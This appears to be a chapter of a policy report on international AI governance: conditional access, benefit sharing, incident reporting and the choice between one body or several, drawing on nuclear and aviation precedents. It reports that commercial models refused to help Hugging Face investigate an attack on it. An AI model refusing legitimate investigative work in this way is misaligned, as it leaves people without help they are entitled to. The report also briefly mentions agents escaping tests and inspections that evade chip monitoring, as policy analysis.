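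The WHO's members responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Vaccine manufacturers that want samples sign contracts with the WHO before a pandemic begins. They choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10 percent of their pandemic vaccine as they produce it, or reserving at least 10 percent for the WHO at affordable prices. Companies that use the WHO's flu laboratories also pay a combined $28 million a year towards preparedness. The WHO has already received money from these payments, but the vaccine commitments remain untested because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009.

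The Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's members adopted in May 2025, would extend this approach to other diseases. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests. They would donate at least half of that, and the WHO could buy the rest at affordable prices.

These terms are not yet in force. The members left the details of the exchange to an annex, which they hoped to adopt in May 2026 but have still not finished. States cannot sign the agreement until the annex is done, and 60 of them must then ratify it. Many developing countries want companies to accept binding terms before they receive samples or genetic data, while countries with large drug industries want more flexibility and fast access. The United States, home to several major manufacturers, left the WHO in January 2026, though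 American companies could still sign contracts.

Genetic data is the hardest part of virus-sharing agreements because a company that can download a virus's genetic sequence may be able to develop a vaccine without the physical sample, so it has less reason to sign a contract. Conditions on access to AI models would have the same weakness if recipients could freely download a similar one.

### Conditional access to AI

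Conditional access means supplying a technology only to those who accept stated safeguards. Its simplest form for AI is hosted use, in which the model stays on the developer's computers. Stafford and Trager mention this as a way to compensate a trailing state without revealing how the technology works. But as with money, the recipient learns little about building AI. Over time it becomes less able to resume the race, so the leader has less reason to keep supplying it.

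The supplier can also limit what recipients do with the model. For example, it could let a health ministry summarise medical records but block help with cyberattacks. Limiting the number of requests makes it harder for a recipient to collect the model's answers and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. But a supplier that checks for such misuse may see a foreign government's confidential documents. Recipients might therefore insist that the model run on computers inside their own borders, which would make its weights easier to steal.

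The supplier cannot tell from usage limits whether the recipient is training a forbidden system elsewhere, so it would also want inspections. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes compliance reviews at fixed intervals and AI chips that automatically record their use, much as nuclear plants keep operating records for the IAEA. The inspections could start small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. But a government that wanted to cheat would use chips without recorders, just as Iraq built facilities that inspectors did not know of.

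A supplier can respond to a breach by ending hosted access, but this deters only a recipient that values that access. In June 1994 the IAEA suspended its non-medical aid to North Korea, which had obstructed inspections. North Korea left the agency a few days later, because the aid was worth far less to it than its nuclear programme.

The exemption for medical aid is worth copying, because cutting off an entire country's AI access could disable hospital systems and harm patients who had no part in the violation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* favours graduated responses. For hosted AI, this could mean suspending the offending laboratory first, then other government users, while keeping hospitals connected throughout.

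Someone also has to decide whether a breach has occurred. If the supplier's government decides alone, it could threaten disconnection in an unrelated trade dispute. In the nuclear system, IAEA inspectors report to the agency's board, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that only the Council can impose sanctions. This division of roles protects recipients from a supplier that would otherwise judge breaches itself, but a permanent member of the Council can veto action against itself or an ally.

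Competition between suppliers could weaken the conditions. The Singapore Consensus estimates that published models are less than about a year behind the frontier, so suppliers can threaten to withdraw only the advantage of newer systems. Miller cites research suggesting that competition among nuclear suppliers pushed them to relax their export standards. They eventually coordinated, and from 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group required inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. The United States and China would find it harder to coordinate on AI, since both are using it to win partners.

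### Whether the leaders would deliver

A trailing state may give up its programme and then receive less than the leader promised. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, writes that much of the global South believes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has under-delivered on its promise of peaceful technology. He proposes a binding agreement on extreme AI risks that would apply only to the largest systems, and argues that most countries will reject it unless access to AI is "real, funded, and early".

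The more a trailing state doubts that the leader will deliver the promised benefits, the larger the promise it needs. In the earlier example, the trailing state needed a transfer of 2. If it thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that the leader will deliver, it needs a promise of 4. At 20 percent it needs a promise of 10, which is everything the leader gains, so no deal is possible if sharing carries any added risk.

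Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors and fuel oil. The target date for the first reactor was 2003, but an American-led consortium did not begin construction until August 2002. That October the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret, so each government could claim that the other had broken the agreement first. Construction stopped the following year, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

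Leaders can make their promises more believable by paying in advance, as donors did for the fuel bank, or by giving things they cannot take back, such as training and model weights. But a recipient that cheats would keep those benefits. Small exchanges on a fixed schedule reduce the problem for both sides, because either can stop before losing much if the other doesn't deliver.

### Entrenchment and influence

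Even a leader that keeps its promises may use the bargain to stay ahead permanently. In Stafford and Trager's agreement, the leader always reaches transformative AI first and does not share that last discovery. The trailing state accepts this because racing would be worse for it, but being better than a race is a low standard for fairness. The model also leaves out the effects on every other country.

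*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that arrangements run by a club of advanced states risk deepening global inequality, and notes that critics say the same of the nuclear regime. The NPT originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and states without nuclear weapons lost the option of letting it lapse if the nuclear-armed states failed to disarm. An AI agreement could avoid this by expiring unless its members renewed it, although a shorter agreement would give the leading states less reason to share benefits. An AI agreement could also limit the leading states themselves.

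Poorer states may join such an agreement and still have little say in it. The IAEA's board has 13 seats reserved for states with advanced nuclear technology and 22 filled by election, according to *Governing dual-use technologies*. The elected members therefore have a majority. However, the Nuclear Suppliers Group sets its export guidelines separately, and most countries that buy nuclear technology do not belong to it.

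For AI, Stauffacher cites a UN finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of the major governance initiatives. He wants donors to pay for officials and researchers from these countries to take part in negotiations. This would help them follow the talks and make proposals, but it would not give them the influence Indonesia gained over flu vaccines by withholding something richer countries needed. Few poor countries have anything comparable to withhold in AI, and most could not train a system large enough to fall under Stauffacher's limits. The countries leading in AI would still benefit from their signatures, because a developer could otherwise escape the limits by moving its computers to a country that had not signed.

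## One organisation or several

Benefit sharing is tied to regulation when countries are offered AI benefits in return for accepting limits. Emergency response and joint research also depend partly on regulation, and all three tasks depend on one another. Governments therefore have to decide whether one organisation should handle them all.

### How the tasks depend on one another

Responders depend on incident reports and on earlier research into stopping dangerous systems. Researchers also learn from incidents. For example, when commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the attack on it, developers learned of a specific fault to correct.

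Benefit sharing can supply some of what responders need. A warning about a software flaw is useless to a hospital with nobody to fix the flaw. Stauffacher therefore wants aid programmes to teach incident response and model evaluation as a permanent part of ordinary technical cooperation.

Technical help can also make governments more willing to report incidents. The government described earlier loses 10 units by reporting an incident and 40 if caught hiding it, so it reports only if the chance of exposure is above 25 percent. If reporting also brings help worth 6, the net loss from reporting falls to 4 and the threshold falls to 10 percent. But this works only on governments that need the help. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, have their own specialists and would gain much less.

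The tasks can also conflict. The Carnegie Endowment sees a tension between giving everyone access to AI and reducing the risk of misuse. Publishing a model's weights is one of the cheapest ways to share it, but responders can never recall copies that others have downloaded.

### What can begin without binding rules

| Task | What willing states can start now | What needs binding rules |
|---|---|---|
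| Emergency response | Contact points, exercises, voluntary alerts, help on request | Compulsory reports from companies; shutting down a system against its owner's wishes |
| Joint research | Shared tests, published studies, a common laboratory | A ban on rival projects |
| Benefit sharing | Grants, training, open datasets, cheap access | Compulsory contributions; access that depends on inspection |

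Some of the rules in the last column do not need a treaty. A country can require its own companies to report incidents, as Australia plans to, and then pass the reports on voluntarily. A contract can make access to a model depend on inspection. States need a treaty mainly when they want one another to give something up, such as the freedom to build a rival to a joint project.

Voluntary work is also easy to abandon. The United States, for example, joined the safety institutes' first joint test but not the third.

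### The argument for combining them

Few people can work out why an AI agent escaped from a test. In a single organisation, the same specialists could study models, respond to emergencies and train staff from other countries, whereas three organisations would compete to hire them. A separate emergency team would also have little to do between incidents.

The IAEA already combines these kinds of work. It inspects and assists its members, runs laboratories, and keeps an emergency centre open at all hours. Its knowledge of inspection is also useful for assistance, as in COMPASS, a programme it started in 2020 to help states build the capacity to carry out safeguards.

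One organisation could also offer a package that gives every state something it wants. The table gives invented gains and losses for three states.

| | State with frontier developers | State with strong universities | Poor state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency response | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Joint research | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| Benefit sharing | −2 | −1 | 6 |
| All three together | 2 | 5 | 6 |

Each task on its own would leave at least one state worse off. The poor state, for example, would have to staff an emergency contact point that it rarely used. All three states gain from the tasks as a package, but the state with frontier developers would gain more by joining only the emergency scheme. It will therefore accept the package only if the others refuse to offer that scheme separately.

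Packages also take a long time to negotiate. Governments negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea from 1973 to 1982 as a single deal covering navigation, fishing and mining of the deep seabed. The United States refused to sign because of the mining terms, which would have made companies share technology with an international body. Governments dropped that requirement in 1994, the year the convention took effect, but the United States has still not joined. If governments tied emergency contacts to an agreement on sharing AI income, they could go without those contacts for years.

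### A promoter that also regulates

A body that promotes a technology may be slow to admit that it is dangerous. The usual example is the US Atomic Energy Commission. From 1954 American law required it both to encourage a private nuclear power industry and to regulate that industry's safety.

In 1957 the Commission published an estimate that the worst accident at a power reactor could kill about 3,400 people. Its experts repeated the study in 1964 and 1965 for the larger reactors then planned, and found that the toll could reach 45,000. The Commission did not release the papers from the second study until 1973, after critics demanded them under the freedom of information law.

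Congress abolished the Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety the following January, and a separate agency took over research and development. The conflict of interest was only part of the reason. Congress was also responding to the oil crisis, which had created demand for a single energy research agency.

The division did not fully solve the problem. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, a presidential inquiry concluded that the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator. Much of the regulator's staff had come from the old Commission.

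The IAEA has held both roles since 1957. Its statute requires it to enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to "peace, health and prosperity" and to check that its help does not serve military purposes. Its conflict of interest is milder than the Atomic Energy Commission's was, because its inspectors look for material diverted to weapons, and finding some would embarrass the state responsible without showing that nuclear power is unsafe. The IAEA also leaves reactor licensing to national regulators.

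An AI organisation would be closer to the American case. If its donors judged it by how many people used the systems it supplied, its staff would find it hard to announce that one of those systems was dangerous. Separate budgets and directors would help, but Three Mile Island suggests that separate staff matter too.

### A rescuer that also punishes

States may not report accidents to an organisation that punishes them for breaking rules. Aviation offers some evidence for this. The American aviation regulator began its confidential reporting programme in 1975 and handed it to NASA a year later, because pilots were wary of reporting to an agency that could take away their licences.

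In 2001 Denmark passed a law protecting air traffic controllers and pilots from punishment for mistakes they reported. Reports from air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to 980. The protection cannot account for the whole increase, because the law also made it an offence not to report.

The Danish law suggests that the effect of punishment depends on which act is punished. In the example above, help worth 6 had lowered the threshold for reporting to 10 percent. If the organisation also imposed a penalty of 10 for every incident a government reported, the threshold would rise to 35 percent. If it instead imposed a penalty of 40 only for hiding an incident, the threshold would fall to 5 percent.

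Accidents would be harder to separate from violations in AI than in nuclear energy. An accident at a power station is not evidence that a country is building a bomb, so a government can report the accident without confessing to a breach of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If a treaty banned AI models above a certain size, the escape of an agent might reveal that a government had allowed a banned model. A promise not to punish governments for anything they reported would then protect the worst violators, but without that promise governments would most want to hide the most dangerous accidents.

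One compromise is to have a separate office receive reports and forbid it to pass them to inspectors unless other countries are in continuing danger. Those who investigate causes may also need to be independent of the regulator, since it could be partly at fault. For this reason, Congress removed the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, from the Department of Transportation around the time it divided the Atomic Energy Commission.

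### Four designs

The main published designs range from a single UN platform to a loose network. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) describes a UN-centred system. Researchers from Beijing and Cambridge led the work for the Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual event the Chinese government hosts. Stauffacher's plan, written for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, has a narrow core of binding rules with voluntary cooperation around it.

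*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a treaty that sets general aims, followed by separate agreements, called protocols, on particular problems. The Carnegie Endowment expects several separate bodies, and *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a network is also the best arrangement.

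| | UN-centred system | Narrow binding core | Framework convention | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency response | A new platform under the General Assembly | No dedicated responder; existing bodies agree on a format for incident reports | None of the five proposed bodies | OECD and safety institutes collect reports; a new crisis mechanism could respond |
| Joint research | Shared testing platforms | Safety institutes, possibly a "CERN for AI" | An international laboratory | Safety institutes, universities and company groups |
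| Benefit sharing | Development banks, special funds and technology sharing | Development banks and aid agencies | Later protocols; the laboratory also works for global benefit | Development banks, aid agencies, foundations and companies, with the UN as organiser |

The World Internet Conference gives its platform the widest role. The UN General Assembly would authorise the platform, which would build on the UN's existing office for digital technology. In an emergency, states would act together to suspend dangerous research, restrict flows of money and technology, or halt the use of a system. The Conference cites the WHO's emergency committee as a precedent, but that committee only gives advice. Halting a company's research would require national governments to act, and only a new treaty or a Security Council decision could oblige them to, though the Conference expects conventions to create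 such duties gradually.

Its funding proposals are more practical. Development banks would issue bonds to fund AI projects, and borrowers that met agreed targets for building their own capacity would have part of their debt cancelled.

Stauffacher models his proposal on the banking reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system. His binding rules would cover AI systems that were trained with more than about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations and were far more capable than earlier systems. States would keep control of almost everything else. This narrow scope makes agreement easier, but it suits emergency response poorly because many copies of a smaller model could also cause an emergency. Voluntary cooperation would have to cover those cases.

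The framework convention takes the lesson of the Atomic Energy Commission furthest. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would start with a safety protocol and five bodies: a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency for standards and monitoring, a laboratory, and an adjudicator for disputes. Only the laboratory could train models above a set level of risk. It would need the council's permission, given on the agency's recommendation, so it would not regulate itself. Oddly, the plan is concerned mainly with catastrophe but gives none of these bodies the job of responding to one, although the agency could presumably take it on.

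Benefit sharing would come in other protocols, which states could negotiate at the same time or later. The gap between a convention and its protocols has varied widely. The Montreal Protocol followed the framework convention on the ozone layer by two years. The Convention on Biological Diversity dates from 1992, but its members did not adopt the Nagoya Protocol, on sharing the benefits of genetic resources, until 2010, and that protocol took effect in 2014. Separate protocols also remove the tie between safety and benefit sharing, since a rich state could join the safety protocol and ignore the one on benefits.

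Kerry and colleagues defend the network by comparing it to the internet, where traffic takes another route if one connection fails. Several bodies working on the same problem can try different solutions, and a dispute in one need not stop the others. They cite the voluntary code for AI developers that the G7 adopted in 2023. The OECD then built a system for companies to report how they apply it, and dozens of governments outside the G7 gave their support.

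The comparison with the internet is less convincing for emergencies. Internet equipment reroutes traffic automatically, but an official with an urgent warning has to know whom to call. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that the internet's loose arrangements left engineers to add security afterwards. The Carnegie Endowment accepts that networks leave gaps and let states choose whichever body suits them. For emergency response, governments could fix much of this by naming one office to receive warnings and leaving the other tasks spread across several bodies.

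### The UN's Panel and Dialogue

The UN created two bodies for AI in 2025, and neither can carry out any of the three tasks in full. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve as individuals and report regularly on the evidence. Dickinson calls its role "scientific rather than regulatory". It can describe a growing danger, but it does not inspect developers, run laboratories or issue emergency alerts.

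The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments, companies and other groups. Its mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* (2026), is to "discuss international cooperation" and share good practice. It can recommend that states pay for training or report incidents, but it cannot oblige them to. The resolution that created both bodies limits them to non-military AI.

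Stauffacher would give the Panel and the Dialogue more to do. The Panel would review the computing threshold for his proposed binding rules, and states would negotiate the exchange of limits for access in the Dialogue. If the Panel's figure automatically determined which companies had legal duties, the Panel would be regulating. It could stay within its present role by recommending a figure for states to adopt.

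The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) counts delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

The meeting's two chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of the discussion, which commits nobody to anything. The recurring themes CADE identifies include closing the AI gap between countries, building capacity and infrastructure, and protecting human rights and children. These are closer to benefit sharing than to emergency response. The next Dialogue is due in New York in 2027.

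### What governments want

The United States opposes giving the UN authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. But the United States has since agreed to an incident channel with China, so it does not object to all cooperation on AI emergencies.

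China wants the UN at the centre of international AI governance. Kerry and colleagues contrast China's preference for bodies in which member states decide with the earlier American preference for involving companies and other groups. China has also founded its own organisation for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai. The organisation gives China a place to work with developing countries if the UN makes little progress, but it could also draw attention and money away from the UN.

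States without frontier developers do not all want the same thing. Singapore and Kenya, for instance, already test models with the safety institutes, but many developing countries put financing first. South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, called for existing commitments to be backed by financing and measurable progress in its statement to the Dialogue, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The gap in AI use that these countries want to close is growing. The head of the UN's telecommunication agency said that use of generative AI was rising nearly twice as fast in the global North as in the global South (Okic, *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer*).

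A UN fund would meet part of this demand, but governments disagree about who should run it. Kerry and colleagues report that the UN's advisers and an early draft of the Global Digital Compact proposed a fund under the UN Secretariat. In 2024 the General Assembly did not support this proposal and instead called for partnerships and the use of existing bodies.

The Carnegie Endowment thinks rivalry between the West and China gives poorer countries some leverage, because both sides want their support. Those countries could use it best in a negotiation that covered both emergencies and benefits, but governments tend to discuss the two in different forums. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), incident sharing was on the agenda when France hosted the G7 in 2026, and France invited only a few developing countries, including India, Kenya and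 Brazil. Most other developing countries can ask for money at the UN, but they are absent from the meetings where richer states say what they want in return.
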